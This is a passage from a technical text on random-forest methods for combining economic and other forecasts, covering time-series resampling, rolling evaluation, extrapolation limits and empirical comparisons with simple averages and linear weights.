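The alternatives to training errors also have problems. Using only out-of-bag errors would leave 63 percent of the error matrix empty, and nonlinear shrinkage needs a full matrix. With eighty quarters of data, two trees would have only about 11 left-out quarters in common. Cross-validation would grow new trees, whose errors are a poor guide to those of the trees that need weights. The better defence of training errors is that the resulting weights did well on test data.

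### Forecasting inflation

That defence did not at first extend to time series, where Beck, Kozbur and Wolf reported in 2023 that the method had not beaten the ordinary forest overall. They suggested that μ and Σ are harder to estimate from such data, and that trees that did well in the past may not do well after conditions change.

In *Forecasting inflation with the hedged random forest*, Beck and Wolf (2026) gave recent errors more weight. The latest month gets a weight of 0.15, and each earlier month gets 15 percent less than the one after it. The weighted errors are about as informative as an equal-weighted average over 12 months, which is very little for estimating Σ, the covariance matrix of the errors of 500 trees. Beck and Wolf therefore also applied linear shrinkage to Σ and to the mean errors μ.

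They forecast six measures of annual inflation, four for the United States and two for Switzerland, from January 1990 to March 2025. The forests had 464 inputs, mostly US economic indicators and their past values, and were trained on a moving 30-year window. For each horizon from 1 to 12 months, the forests predicted the monthly price changes up to that point, which Beck and Wolf compounded into an annual rate. The table shows how much the hedged forest reduced the root mean squared error relative to equal weights. A negative figure means the hedged forest had the larger error. Core measures exclude food and energy. The last column uses the estimators designed for independent data.

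| Inflation measure | 1 month ahead | 6 months | 12 months | Average, all horizons | Average, original estimators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US consumer prices | 0.7% | 4.5% | 3.7% | 3.4% | 1.4% |
| US consumer prices, core | 1.7% | 6.6% | 7.6% | 6.0% | −0.7% |
| US consumption expenditure | 0.5% | 5.4% | 4.1% | 4.2% | 1.4% |
| US consumption expenditure, core | 2.8% | 4.7% | 6.3% | 5.0% | −0.4% |
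| Swiss consumer prices | 1.0% | 3.4% | 5.0% | 3.2% | −2.7% |
| Swiss consumer prices, core | 4.2% | 8.7% | 9.9% | 8.2% | 1.0% |

The gains are modest but consistent. For squared errors, 61 of the 72 combinations of measure and horizon had p-values below 0.1, although the tests were one-sided and the combinations overlap heavily. The gains are smaller at one month, perhaps because a single month's price change is mostly noise, which no weighting can remove. Over several months the noise partly cancels out, and persistent errors matter more.

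Almost all of the improvement depends on emphasizing recent errors and on the shrinkage that goes with it. In an earlier draft of *Forecasting Inflation With the Hedged Random Forest*, Beck and Wolf (2025) also tried a much slower decay, equivalent to averaging over about 99 months. The average gains for the six measures then ranged from 1.6 to 4.3 percent, compared with 2.8 to 7.0 percent in the draft's main results. The hedged forest gained most after recessions, which also suggests that the weights help by adapting to changed conditions.

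For US consumer prices, the negative weights typically added up to about −0.25 and never reached the limit of −0.5, so shrinkage alone kept the weights moderate.

These forests learned from almost 350 months of data, and the smallest training sets in the benchmark tests had 200 observations. A forecaster with eighty quarters of data has much less for estimating weights, and should keep them equal unless estimated weights have clearly done better in past real-time forecasts.

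## Forecast data in time order: dependence, short records and trends

Eighty quarters is a short record, and it contains less information than eighty independent observations because neighbouring quarters resemble each other. Suppose a panel predicts growth over the coming year, and each forecast error is the sum of four independent quarterly shocks of equal variance. Forecasts made one quarter apart share three of the four shocks, so their errors have a correlation of 0.75. The correlation falls to 0.5 at two quarters, 0.25 at three and zero after that. The variance of the average error is then about 1 + 2 × (0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 4 times what it would be with independent errors, so eighty quarters allow a constant bias to be estimated about as precisely as twenty independent quarters would.

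### Drawing single periods

In a forest, the ordinary bootstrap destroys only part of the data's time structure. Each draw keeps a period's component forecasts and outcome together, and the order of the rows doesn't affect the tree, as Goehry, Yan and colleagues (2023) note in *Random Forests for Time Series*. The harm comes from which periods end up in the same sample. Because periods are drawn one at a time from the whole record, nearly every tree's sample contains some quarters from every episode, so the chance features of each episode affect all the trees.

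For example, with eighty quarters of data and the overlapping errors described above, the correlation between two bootstrapped sample means rises from about 0.5 to about 0.8.

Dependence also makes the out-of-bag error too low. When a bootstrap sample of eighty quarters omits a given quarter, it contains at least one of the two adjacent quarters 87 percent of the time. If the forest gives an adjacent quarter a weight of 0.2, and the noise in the two outcomes has a correlation of 0.75, the correlation lowers the expected squared error by 2 × 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.3 times the noise variance. A real year-ahead forecast does not have this reduction, because the latest known outcome shares no shocks with the one it predicts.

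### Block resampling

Block resampling draws runs of consecutive periods. *The Impact of Climatic Factors on Respiratory Pharmaceutical Demand*, a 2025 comparison of forecasting models for Greece, sets out the most common version, the moving block bootstrap, for a random forest:

1. Choose a block length ℓ and list the n − ℓ + 1 overlapping blocks of ℓ consecutive periods.
2. Draw n/ℓ blocks at random with replacement, rounding the number up.
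3. Join the blocks and cut the result to n rows.
4. Use these rows in place of one tree's bootstrap sample. The rest of the forest algorithm is unchanged.

The retailer's eight quarters give seven overlapping blocks of two, from quarters 1–2 to quarters 7–8. Drawing blocks 2–3, 5–6, 2–3 and 7–8 produces a sample that contains quarters 2 and 3 twice and omits quarters 1 and 4.

In the year-ahead example, resampling in blocks of eight quarters lowers the correlation between two resampled means from about 0.8 to just under 0.6. It also raises the variance of each mean, so the average of many means is no more accurate than before. As with ordinary bagging, any gain must come from the unstable parts of the tree.

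Moving blocks underrepresent the latest quarter, because it belongs to only one block. With eighty quarters and blocks of eight, only about 13 percent of the trees use it. The circular version treats the first quarter as following the last, which gives every quarter the same chance of being used, about 65 percent. It also makes the out-of-bag error more realistic than drawing quarters individually does. When a tree omits a quarter, its sample includes at least one adjacent quarter only 25 percent of the time, instead of 87 percent. A third version cuts the record into blocks that don't overlap, but that leaves only ten different blocks to draw from.

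### What blocks have gained

Goehry and colleagues tested all three versions on the hourly electricity load of a university laboratory building, forecasting 24 hours ahead. They trained the forests on January to October 2015, chose the block length on November and tested on December. Using blocks lowered the average root mean squared error by up to 11 percent, and the best block length was about 24 hours, one daily cycle. The advantage disappeared when they shuffled the training data first, which is good evidence that it came from the time structure.

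The results were weaker on more varied data. The block version beat the ordinary forest on 57 to 59 percent of the quarterly and monthly series in the M3 forecasting competition, but on only 49 to 52 percent of those in the larger M4 competition.

Seasonality may explain the difference. Teguemne Fokam, Jentsch and colleagues (2024), in *AR-Sieve Bootstrap for the Random Forest and a simulation-based comparison with rangerts*, simulated 25 processes without seasonal patterns, each at three lengths. Block forests did about as well as ordinary ones. Forests using the AR-sieve bootstrap did better. This method fits an autoregression, which predicts a series from its own past values, and resamples the residuals to generate artificial series. Its median squared error was lower than that of the other forests by up to 13 percent one step ahead and 16 percent five steps ahead. But most of the simulated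 processes were linear, and the fitted autoregression alone ranked slightly ahead of the forest built on it. To use the method for combining forecasts, a forecaster would also have to generate artificial component forecasts to go with each artificial outcome.

In *A Simple and Effective Random Forest Modelling for Nonlinear Time Series Data*, Zhang, Lu and Zheng (2025) keep every period in every tree and give each one a random weight with a mean of one. They argue that this preserves the dependence that resampling breaks. This is hard to accept, because a bootstrap sample also amounts to random weights with a mean of one (0, 1, 2 and so on), and a tree ignores the order of its rows in either case. The new weights are smoother, which may help for other reasons. On daily UK COVID-19 cases, their forest with mtry set to one third of the predictors had errors 2 to 5 percent lower than an ordinary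 forest's, depending on the number of past values used as inputs. A block forest did 6 percent better than the ordinary one with 7 past values, but 3 to 4 percent worse with 14 or 21. The test covered only 21 days.

Practice remains divided on whether to resample blocks or single observations. *Machine Learning Advances for Time Series Forecasting* (2020) routinely uses blocks, while *Opening the Black Box* (2025), a study of Singapore's GDP growth, draws single observations for simplicity and leaves open how much blocks would help. Component forecasts usually account for the season already, so a forecaster who combines them should expect a smaller gain than the 11 percent from the laboratory building.

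### Consistency under dependence

A method is consistent if its error in estimating the expected outcome shrinks to zero as the record grows. The proofs of consistency for dependent data require a stationary series, meaning one whose statistical behaviour doesn't change over time, and dependence that fades as the gap between periods grows.

Goehry (2020), in *Random Forests for Time-Dependent Processes*, proves consistency for forests that draw periods without replacement and stop splitting early. If each tree uses *a* periods and dependence between periods *m* apart fades like *m*^(−*r*), the number of leaves must grow more slowly than about *a*^(*r*/(1+*r*)), which is the square root of *a* when *r* = 1. Stronger dependence therefore requires shallower trees. The proof also assumes that the expected outcome is a sum of separate functions of the inputs, that the noise is independent, and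 that the inputs are uniform on a cube. The last assumption makes the inputs independent of each other, which component forecasts are not.

*Modeling of time series using random forests* (Davis and Nielsen, 2020) drops that condition, but its inputs are past values of the outcome itself. It assumes a bounded, smooth response and independent errors with light tails, and it omits the bootstrap. The minimum leaf size must grow faster than (log n)⁴, which is already 369 for n = 80. This condition concerns growth rates and sets no minimum for any particular record, but a forest with leaves of five is far from what the theory describes.

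Zhang and colleagues allow other inputs, and their result holds uniformly over all input values, but their condition on the inputs excludes normally distributed forecasts that are correlated with each other. They acknowledge that their error bounds are no better for a forest than for a single tree, so the theory doesn't account for the benefit of averaging. Errors from overlapping year-ahead forecasts violate the assumption, made in all three papers, that noise is independent.

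### Rolling-origin evaluation

Even with blocks, out-of-bag error uses later quarters to predict earlier ones. Rolling-origin evaluation avoids this by training only on quarters before the one being predicted, as a forecaster must. With eighty quarters of data and forecasts one quarter ahead, the forecaster grows a forest on quarters 1 to 40 and predicts quarter 41, then grows a new forest on quarters 1 to 41 and predicts quarter 42, continuing through quarter 80. This gives forty forecasts to compare with outcomes and with the simple average.

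At each forecast date, every choice has to rely only on data available by then. The forecaster chooses mtry and the block length using only earlier quarters, and uses the growth figures published by that date instead of later revisions. For year-ahead forecasts, the three most recent sets of forecasts before each date have no outcomes yet, so the forest can't train on them.

The training record can expand, as in this example, or keep a fixed length and drop the oldest quarter each time. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer an expanding record for short series because it uses all the history. *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* (2022) describes a compromise in which the record expands at first and then keeps a fixed length.

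The drawback is a small test set. Under the assumptions of the earlier tuning example, the standard error of the difference between two equally good forests rises from about 4 percent of the mean squared error with eighty test quarters to 6 percent with forty. Cross-validation on whole blocks uses more of the data. Roberts (2017) reviewed ecological simulations and case studies and found block cross-validation more appropriate than random cross-validation in nearly all of them, but warned that leaving out a block can force a model to extrapolate. If the block contains the only deep recession, a forest trained on the other blocks can't predict outcomes that low, and the test will overstate the error to expect in ordinary quarters.

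### Eighty quarters and thirty forecasters

The table shows how many of the 51 or so different quarters in a bootstrap sample reach each leaf if every split divides its group in half.

| Stopping rule | Splits above each leaf | Leaves | Rows per leaf | Different quarters per leaf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least 10 rows in each leaf | 3 | 8 | 10 | about 6 |
| Stop at groups of about 5 rows | 4 | 16 | 5 | about 3 |
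| Stop at single quarters | about 6 | 51 | 1.6 | 1 |

Under the second rule, which is close to the default in the R packages, a tree has 15 splits, so it uses at most half of the thirty forecasters. Each of the tree's predictions depends on at most four of them. A forest of 500 trees has 7,500 splits, so every forecaster is used somewhere, but the lowest splits are based on very little data.

If a group of ten rows comes from six different quarters, a forecaster whose numbers are unrelated to the outcome still has a 10 percent chance of separating the three highest outcomes from the three lowest. With an mtry of 10 and ten such forecasters to choose from, the chance that at least one does so is 65 percent, if their numbers are independent. Trees reach groups this small one split sooner in the first rounds of a rolling-origin test, when only forty quarters are available for training.

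One response is to use larger leaves. Another is to replace the thirty inputs with a few summaries, such as the panel's mean, its spread and the averages of two or three groups of similar forecasters. This discards individual track records, but eighty quarters are too few to estimate thirty of those reliably.

### Forecasters who come and go

Real panels of forecasters also have gaps. *On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* (2020) lists 103 forecasters in the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters between 1999 and 2019, none of whom took part in every round. Dropping everyone who missed more than four rounds in a row left 18.

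A combined forecast can change without any news when forecasters join or leave the panel. Suppose four forecasters predict 2, 2, 2 and 4 percent, and the fourth then leaves. The simple average falls from 2.5 to 2.0 although nobody has revised their forecast. *Predictive Synthesis under Sporadic Participation* (2026) warns of such artificial movements when a rule designed for a fixed panel is applied to a changing one. In a forest, the missing forecast can also send the whole set of forecasts to different leaves.

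Replacing the missing fourth forecast with the average of the others, 2 percent, leaves the combined forecast at 2.0 percent. This assumes that the fourth forecaster would have agreed with the rest, and it understates the panel's disagreement. If the fourth forecaster is usually two points above the others, adding that difference gives 4 percent and restores the average of 2.5 percent. This method assumes that the difference persists, and estimating it takes a reasonably long record for that forecaster.

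*On the Aggregation of Probability Assessments* sorts forecasters into five groups by past performance, replaces each missing forecast with the average for that forecaster's group, and updates the groups after every round. The replacement values use data only from the current and earlier rounds. But the paper selects its 18 forecasters by their participation over the whole period, which nobody could have known in 1999. A strict rolling-origin test would repeat that selection at every date.

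### Forecasts beyond the record

Inflation has risen steadily in this invented record, and the component forecasts have been slightly too low.

| Period | Simple average of forecasts | Outcome | Outcome minus average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 0.2 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 2.1 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 3.0 | 3.4 | 0.4 |
| 4 | 4.0 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 5.0 | 5.5 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 5.5 | 6.0 | 0.5 |

Now every component forecast is 9 percent. A stump that splits on the simple average puts periods 4 to 6 in its upper leaf and predicts 5.4. A tree with a leaf for every period predicts 6.0, the highest value any forest grown on this record can predict.

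*Regression-Enhanced Random Forests* (2019) illustrates this limit with forecasts of corn yields in Iowa. Better seed and technology have raised these yields over time. For 2015, a random forest's root mean squared error was just over 10 percent higher than a linear regression's.

The simplest remedy is to grow the forest on the last column of the table and add its prediction to the new simple average. If a is the simple average and eᵢ = yᵢ − aᵢ is its error in past period i, the forecast becomes

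ŷ = a + Σ wᵢ(x)eᵢ,

where the wᵢ(x) are the forest's weights on past periods. The best stump for the errors splits between periods 2 and 3. Its upper leaf has a mean error of 0.5, so the combined forecast is 9.5 percent. The limit now applies to the correction, which must lie between 0.1 and 0.6. If the component forecasts contain no information about the errors, a forest with large leaves will predict roughly the average past error, and the result will be close to a simple average with a constant bias correction.

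In *Automated univariate time series forecasting with regression trees*, Martínez and Frías (2026) tested a remedy of the same form on the 23,000 yearly series of the M4 competition. They used the last five values of each series as inputs instead of component forecasts. They subtracted the mean of the inputs from the outcome before growing the tree and added it back afterwards. In about 76 percent of the series, future values went outside the past range. The table gives the average error, scaled by the typical year-to-year change in each series.

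| Method | Average scaled error |
|---|---|
| Single tree, no remedy | 7.90 |
| Single tree, dividing by the mean of the inputs | 4.56 |
| Single tree, differencing | 4.02 |
| Single tree, subtracting the mean from the outcome only | 3.53 |
| Single tree, subtracting the mean from outcome and inputs | 3.39 |
| Random forest, subtracting the mean from outcome and inputs | 3.17 |
| ARIMA, a standard statistical model | 3.40 |

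Subtracting the mean from the inputs as well gave a small further gain. With component forecasts, each input becomes a forecaster's distance from the panel average. A new set of forecasts that all equal 9 then resembles past periods in which the panel agreed, whatever the level of inflation was. However, the forest can no longer distinguish booms from slumps unless the level is included as a separate input.

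Differencing means predicting the change since the last known outcome. In the example, inflation rose by 0.5 to 1.3 points each period, so the forecast must lie between 6.5 and 7.3 percent. This range is too low if the panel's forecast of 9 percent is right, but it is safer if the panel is wrong. Martínez and Frías differenced only the series that a statistical test classified as non-stationary. Differencing compared less favorably on average error than on median error, which suggests that it did very poorly on some series.

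### Linear leaves

A third approach puts a small regression in each leaf instead of a mean. Goulet Coulombe (2020), in *The Macroeconomy as a Random Forest*, writes the model as

yₜ = Xₜβₜ + εₜ, with βₜ = F(Sₜ).

Here Xₜ contains a few inputs for the regression, εₜ is noise, and the forest F sets the coefficients βₜ using a larger set of variables Sₜ. Each tree splits the data to separate periods with different coefficients, and a penalty keeps the coefficients in small leaves from becoming extreme. To combine forecasts, a forecaster could put an intercept and the simple average in Xₜ, and the component forecasts in Sₜ.

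The main argument for linear leaves is that they suit short records. An ordinary tree needs many splits to approximate a straight line, and a short series may run out of observations before the tree can find subtler patterns. A regression within each leaf captures the line with one slope, so the tree can use its splits for real changes in the relationship. In Goulet Coulombe's tests on US economic data, forests with linear leaves forecast better than the alternatives for almost all variables and horizons, and one version predicted the sharp rise in unemployment in 2008. The inputs in these tests were economic variables, so the gains may be smaller when the inputs are component forecasts.

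In the inflation example, an unpenalized regression on periods 3 to 6 has a slope of 1.03 and predicts 9.6 percent. The slope is sensitive to small changes in the data. If the last outcome had been 6.5 instead of 6.0, the regression would predict 10.5 percent. The corrected simple average, with the same four periods in its upper leaf, would rise only from 9.5 to 9.6 percent.

| Method | Forecast when all component forecasts are 9 | Assumption |
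|---|---|---|
| Forest on outcomes | at most 6.0 | Outcomes stay within their past range |
| Differencing | 6.5 to 7.3 | Changes stay within their past range |
| Corrected simple average | 9.1 to 9.6 | Errors of the simple average stay within their past range |
| Linear leaf (periods 3 to 6) | 9.6 | The line in the leaf continues beyond the record |

When the record is short, the corrected simple average is the best starting point, because the panel's average forecast sets the level and the forest estimates only a correction to it.

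### After a structural break

All of these remedies can fail after a structural break, which is a lasting change in how the series behaves. Suppose the simple average was unbiased until a break four quarters ago and has been two points too low since. If the component forecasts look much as they did before, a forest grown on eighty quarters of errors will mix old and new periods and raise the simple average by only about 4/80 × 2 = 0.1 points. Using only the last twenty quarters would increase the correction to 0.4 points but discard the other sixty.

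Differencing may not help much either. The last outcome is already at the new level, but forecasters who still expect the old level predict a fall of two points. A forest trained on a period when such predictions came true will largely follow them.

Adding the date as an input lets a tree separate the periods before and after the break. Goulet Coulombe, whose forests also have this option, notes that a break is much harder to detect without plenty of data on both sides. A tree that requires ten rows in each leaf can rarely isolate four new quarters. After those four quarters, adding the average of their errors to a one-quarter-ahead forecast would correct the full two points. If there had been no break and the errors were independent, the same adjustment would raise the error variance by 25%.

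## How forest combiners perform against simple averages

Forecasters use forests in three ways, and each provides different evidence about combination. A forest can predict the outcome from component forecasts, as the retailer's forest does. Trees can instead choose one forecaster or set the weights on all of them, so the result is one of the component forecasts or a weighted sum of them. A forest can also predict the outcome from economic indicators, without any component forecasts.

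A forest grown on indicators is another forecasting model, so its accuracy is little evidence of how to combine forecasts. In *Density forecasts of inflation*, Lenza, Moutachaker and Paredes (2023) at the European Central Bank grew a forest that predicts euro-area inflation from a large set of indicators, and found it competitive with good linear models and survey forecasts. A panel could include such a forest's forecast, but the panel would still need a combiner. The inflation tests of the hedged random forest also used mostly indicators as predictors.

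### Correcting weather forecasts

A weather service runs its model many times with slightly different starting conditions or assumptions. Each run is a component forecast, and the runs together form an ensemble. *Forest-based methods and ensemble model output statistics for rainfall ensemble forecasting* (2017) notes that ensembles are still biased and that their runs differ too little. Weather services therefore correct them using past forecasts and observations, a step called post-processing. A quantile regression forest does this by using Meinshausen's weights to turn the observations from similar past days into a predicted distribution.

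A forest can correct errors that a constant adjustment would miss. Suppose the ensemble's average forecast of gusts at a valley station is 2 metres per second too low in west winds and 2 too high in east winds, and both winds are equally common. The average error is zero, so a constant adjustment would not help. A tree that splits on wind direction can remove both errors, which lowers the mean squared error by 4 m²/s².

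*Machine learning methods for postprocessing ensemble forecasts of wind gusts* (Schulz and Lerch, 2021) compares eight post-processing methods at 175 German weather stations. The ensemble had 20 runs, which combined four global models with five sets of physical assumptions. Schulz and Lerch trained the methods on forecasts made between December 2010 and the end of 2015, and tested them on 2016. They grew a separate forest for each station and lead time, so each forest had at most about 1,850 days of training data.

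The forest's main inputs were the ensemble's average forecasts of gusts and of 60 other variables, such as temperature, humidity and cloud cover. The simple average of the gust forecasts was therefore an input to the forest, which had to learn how to correct it.

The standard benchmark, EMOS (ensemble model output statistics), also starts from the simple average. It centres the predicted distribution on approximately a + bx̄, where x̄ is the average of the 20 gust forecasts, and widens it when the forecasts are more spread out. The coefficients differ by station and month.

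All eight methods corrected the systematic errors of the raw ensemble. The methods that also used other weather variables, including the forest, produced significantly better forecasts than those that used only the gust forecasts. This is good evidence that the extra variables help but weaker evidence that trees do, because one of the methods that used the extra variables was an extension of EMOS with linear formulas. The neural networks significantly outperformed every other method, including the forest.

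One plausible reason is that each network trained on all 175 stations together and learned a description of each one. A single forest for all stations was less accurate than a separate forest for each station, even though it had far more data. The errors apparently differ so much between stations that the single forest could not make good use of data from other stations.

The forest's forecasts got worse when Schulz and Lerch added the disagreement among the runs on each weather variable as inputs. They suggest that some splits had only irrelevant inputs to choose from, the problem with random splitting described earlier. The linear extension of EMOS did better with these inputs because boosting searches all of them at every step.

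The study also contains a small version of the forecast combination puzzle. In early tests, EMOS got worse when it accounted for the four global models behind the ensemble. But for a method that adjusts each run separately, estimating different coefficients for the four groups of runs improved the forecasts substantially, although it took about 17 times as much computing time.

Forests have done well enough for Météo-France, the French weather service, to use them in its daily operations, according to *Distributional Regression U-Nets for the Postprocessing of Precipitation Ensemble Forecasts* (2024). The paper adds that forests can outperform neural networks at particular locations, but it lists three drawbacks: separate forests can produce inconsistent forecasts for neighbouring places, they take up a lot of storage, and they cannot extrapolate. The inability to extrapolate is serious for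 gusts, because those that most require warnings may be stronger than any in the record.

### Adding analysts' forecasts to a forest

Stock analysts forecast companies' earnings per share, and on average their forecasts are too high. The best-known attempt to correct this with a random forest is *Man versus Machine Learning* (van Binsbergen, Han and Lopez-Lira, 2023). It combined the analysts' forecasts with each company's last reported earnings, its share price and returns, 67 financial ratios and four macroeconomic variables.

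The benchmark is close to a simple average because it comes from a file that summarises the forecasts of the analysts who follow each company. The researchers made forecasts every month from 1986 to 2019, usually training the forest on the most recent year. The test covered between 1.0 and 1.3 million forecasts at each horizon. The table gives the mean squared errors for earnings in dollars per share.

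| Horizon | Analysts' average error | Analysts | Forest | Reduction | Analysts minus a constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.028 | 0.081 | 0.076 | 6% | 0.080 |
| 2 quarters | 0.053 | 0.102 | 0.094 | 8% | 0.099 |
| 3 quarters | 0.072 | 0.132 | 0.121 | 8% | 0.127 |
| 1 year | 0.154 | 0.686 | 0.670 | 2% | 0.662 |
| 2 years | 0.384 | 2.009 | 1.897 | 6% | 1.862 |

The last column, which is not from the study, shows the effect of subtracting the analysts' average error from every forecast. This lowers the mean squared error by the square of that average. At both annual horizons, this correction does better than the forest, though the comparison is somewhat unfair to the forest because nobody in 1986 knew what the average error would be through 2019. At the quarterly horizons, the forest reduced the error by more than twice as much as the constant correction would have, so it must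 have corrected more than a constant bias.

Analysts' forecasts were the most important input, accounting for about 20 percent of the total reduction in squared error from the forest's splits. Past earnings accounted for about 15 percent and the share price for 10 percent. The analysts' forecasts therefore contained information that the other 70 or so variables lacked.

Van Binsbergen and colleagues also reported that linear models predicted earnings less accurately than the analysts did. *Man versus Machine Learning Revisited* (Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa, 2025) disputes the forest's advantage. The original study described a trading strategy that bet against the analysts' predicted errors and earned 1.54 percent a month more than standard risk factors could explain. Zhang, Zhu and Linnainmaa attribute the excess return to look-ahead bias, meaning the procedure used information from after the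 forecast date. The excess return disappeared when they removed the bias. They also found that linear models forecast as accurately as the machine-learning model and made larger trading profits.

The trading strategy used the same forecasts as the table, so the table may also overstate the forest's accuracy. The original researchers had written that their approach involved no data leakage, which shows how easily leakage can enter a rolling test even when its designers are looking for it.

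John Campbell, Zhongjin Lu and colleagues tested a much wider range of models in *Expectations Matter*. The University of Georgia's *Can AI beat your analyst?* reports that 80 percent of their more than 3,000 machine-learning configurations failed to beat the analysts. The most accurate one consistently beat the analysts by correcting predictable biases in their forecasts. These biases, some of them nonlinear, depended mostly on the analysts' earlier errors, the level of the earnings forecast and the share price.

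The best of 3,000 configurations will look good partly by luck. But the best choices stayed the same over time, so a forecaster could plausibly have identified them from earlier data. The advantage over analysts has narrowed in recent years but is still substantial for small companies.

### Trees against averages and linear weights

The forests in the weather and earnings studies used many inputs besides the component forecasts. In *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting*, Bosch, Shchur and colleagues (2025) tested trees that used only the forecasts. They compared 33 combiners on 50 data sets with about 90,000 time series in total, including electricity use, traffic, retail sales and economic indicators.

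The component forecasts came from 11 models. The simplest repeats the value from a year, week or day earlier, and the most advanced is Chronos, a neural network trained on a large collection of other series. Bosch and colleagues trained the combiners on forecasts for five consecutive periods that the models had not seen, then tested the combiners on the next period.

The tree-based combiner was LightGBM, a boosting program, so the results are only indirect evidence about random forests. The table gives average errors relative to the median of the component forecasts. Each row shows the best method of its type. The mean was also tested but ranked below the median.

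| Combiner | Quantile forecasts | Point forecasts |
|---|---|---|
| Median of the component forecasts | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Model with the best past accuracy | 1.001 | 1.026 |
| Weights based on past accuracy | 0.963 | 0.989 |
| Estimated linear weights | 0.947 | 0.975 |
| Boosted trees | 1.011 | 1.033 |
| Multi-layer stacking | 0.945 | 0.954 |

The trees did slightly worse than the median and 6 to 7 percent worse than linear weights. The second comparison slightly favors the linear weights, because it uses the best of 18 linear combiners but the best of only four nonlinear ones. This probably explains only a small part of the gap.

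For point forecasts, the successful linear combiner gave each model a single weight that was the same for every series in a data set. The weights could not be negative and had to sum to one. Estimating 11 weights from thousands of forecasts is much easier than estimating one weight from the retailer's eight quarters. Bosch and colleagues conclude that their results contradict the forecast combination puzzle.

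That conclusion applies best to large data sets and to component forecasts of very uneven quality. With the five most accurate models removed, the advantage of linear weights over the median fell from 5.3 to 2.2 percent for quantile forecasts. A panel of professional forecasters who read the same statistics probably resembles the remaining models, with no member standing out as Chronos does.

Among the eight types of combiner in the main comparison, the trees had the lowest error for quantile forecasts on four of the 50 data sets, compared with three for linear weights. With the weaker set of models, the trees had the lowest error on eight and linear weights on two. But the trees' average error was higher than the median's in both tests, so they must have done badly on other data sets.

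Multi-layer stacking takes advantage of this by averaging the forecasts of 14 different combiners, with weights based on their accuracy in the last training period. It often gave the boosted trees some weight, and it had the lowest average error. It tended to do worse on the 11 data sets where the combiners differed most in accuracy. Bosch and colleagues suspect that one period was too little data to choose the weights for those data sets.

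The trees may have performed poorly on average for several reasons. For quantile forecasts, they received 99 inputs, nine quantiles from each of 11 models, and nearly all of these were predictions of the same thing. The trees also predicted the outcome directly, although the better version first standardised the forecasts to a common scale. They might have done better by predicting the error of the median or mean, as in the corrected simple average. Bosch and colleagues tested neither this version nor a random forest, which is usually less sensitive to noise than boosting.

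### Choosing a model from the features of a series

A retailer with thousands of products has thousands of series to forecast, and experience with one series can help to choose a model for another. FFORMS (feature-based forecast model selection) uses a random forest for this purpose. *Evaluating State of the Art, Forecasting Ensembles- and Meta-learning Strategies* (2022) describes the approach, which has four steps:

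1. For each series in a large collection, calculate features such as the strength of its trend and seasonal pattern.
2. Fit several forecasting models to the series and record which one best predicts a final stretch of data that the models haven't seen.
3. Train a random forest to predict the winning model from the features.
4. For a new series, calculate the same features and use the model that gets the most votes from the trees.

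This forest chooses one of the component models without using their forecasts as inputs. The final forecast is always the chosen model's, so it can fall outside the range of past values if that model predicts such a value.

Its successor, FFORMA (feature-based forecast model averaging), uses boosted trees to set a weight for every model. Let L_ni be the error of model i on series n, and wᵢ(xₙ) the weight that the trees give to model i when the series has features xₙ. FFORMA chooses the trees to minimise

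Σₙ Σᵢ wᵢ(xₙ) L_ni,

where the weights for each series are positive and add up to one.

This criterion averages the errors of the separate models, but it does not measure the error of their combined forecast. Suppose two models have typical errors of 1.0 and 1.2 on one type of series. The criterion is lowest when the first model gets all the weight, even if the models err in opposite directions and their average would beat both. Limits on the boosting keep the weights from becoming that extreme, so FFORMA still averages several models.

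The M4 competition tested forecasting methods on 100,000 series. FFORMA came second, according to *Forecasting large collections of time series* (2023). *FFORMPP* (2019) compares both methods with a third, also called FFORMPP, which predicts each model's error from the features. The table gives the mean absolute error, scaled by the typical past change in each series.

| Method | Forecast it uses | Scaled error |
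|---|---|---|
| FFORMPP | the model with the lowest predicted error | 1.75 |
| FFORMPP | median of the two best | 1.67 |
| FFORMS, random forest | the model with the most votes | 1.65 |
| FFORMPP | median of the four best | 1.57 |
| FFORMA, boosted trees | weighted average of all models | 1.54 |
| Winner of the competition | a hybrid of smoothing and a neural network | 1.53 |

FFORMA's error was about 7 percent lower than that of FFORMS, and lower for all six types of series, from yearly to hourly. But FFORMA both uses boosting instead of a random forest and averages the models instead of selecting one. The FFORMPP rows suggest that averaging was the more important change. With the same predicted errors, using the median of four models instead of the single best one lowered the error by 10 percent.

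Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, who organised the competition, also included a simple average among its benchmarks. It combined three versions of exponential smoothing, a method that gives recent values more weight. Its scaled error was 1.66, almost the same as that of FFORMS. Using a random forest trained on thousands of series to choose a model was therefore little better than averaging three simple models. FFORMA clearly beat that average, which is good evidence that trees can set useful weights when they can learn from many series.

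### Letting trees set the weights on forecasters

A forecaster who follows only one quantity can still let the weights change with economic conditions, even without thousands of series to compare. Tony Chernis and colleagues developed a method for this in *Predictive Density Combination Using a Tree-Based Synthesis Function*. It combines density forecasts, which give a probability distribution for the outcome instead of a single number.

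The method draws a value xⱼₜ at random from each forecaster's distribution for period t and models the outcome as

yₜ = cₜ + Σⱼ (γⱼ + βⱼₜ) xⱼₜ + εₜ.

The total weight on forecaster j has a constant part, γⱼ, and a part that changes over time, βⱼₜ. The intercept cₜ drifts slowly and can capture movements that all the forecasters miss. The noise εₜ can have a larger variance in turbulent times. Repeating the draws many times produces a distribution for the combined forecast.

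Regression trees determine the expected value of each weight. Their inputs, called "weight modifiers", can describe the economy, as a business cycle indicator does, or a single forecaster, as a feature of that forecaster's distribution does. The actual weights can differ randomly from these expected values.

For example, suppose the retailer normally gives forecasts A and B a weight of 0.5 each, and a tree with one split moves 0.2 of the weight from B to A when consumer confidence is falling. With A = 2.5 and B = 4.5, the combined forecast is 3.5 in normal times and 3.1 when confidence is falling. If both forecasts are 10, the combined forecast is always 10, because the tree changes only the weights. A forest that predicts the outcome directly could not predict more than 7, the highest growth on record.

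Chernis and colleagues tested the method by combining forecast distributions for euro-area GDP growth and for US inflation. The GDP growth forecasts came from individual members of the European Central Bank's Survey of Professional Forecasters, and the inflation forecasts came from many regression models with different predictors. The combined forecasts were accurate and well calibrated, meaning that events occurred about as often as the forecasts implied. The method did better mainly because it handled volatile periods well: the global financial crisis in the euro area and the rise in US inflation after the pandemic.

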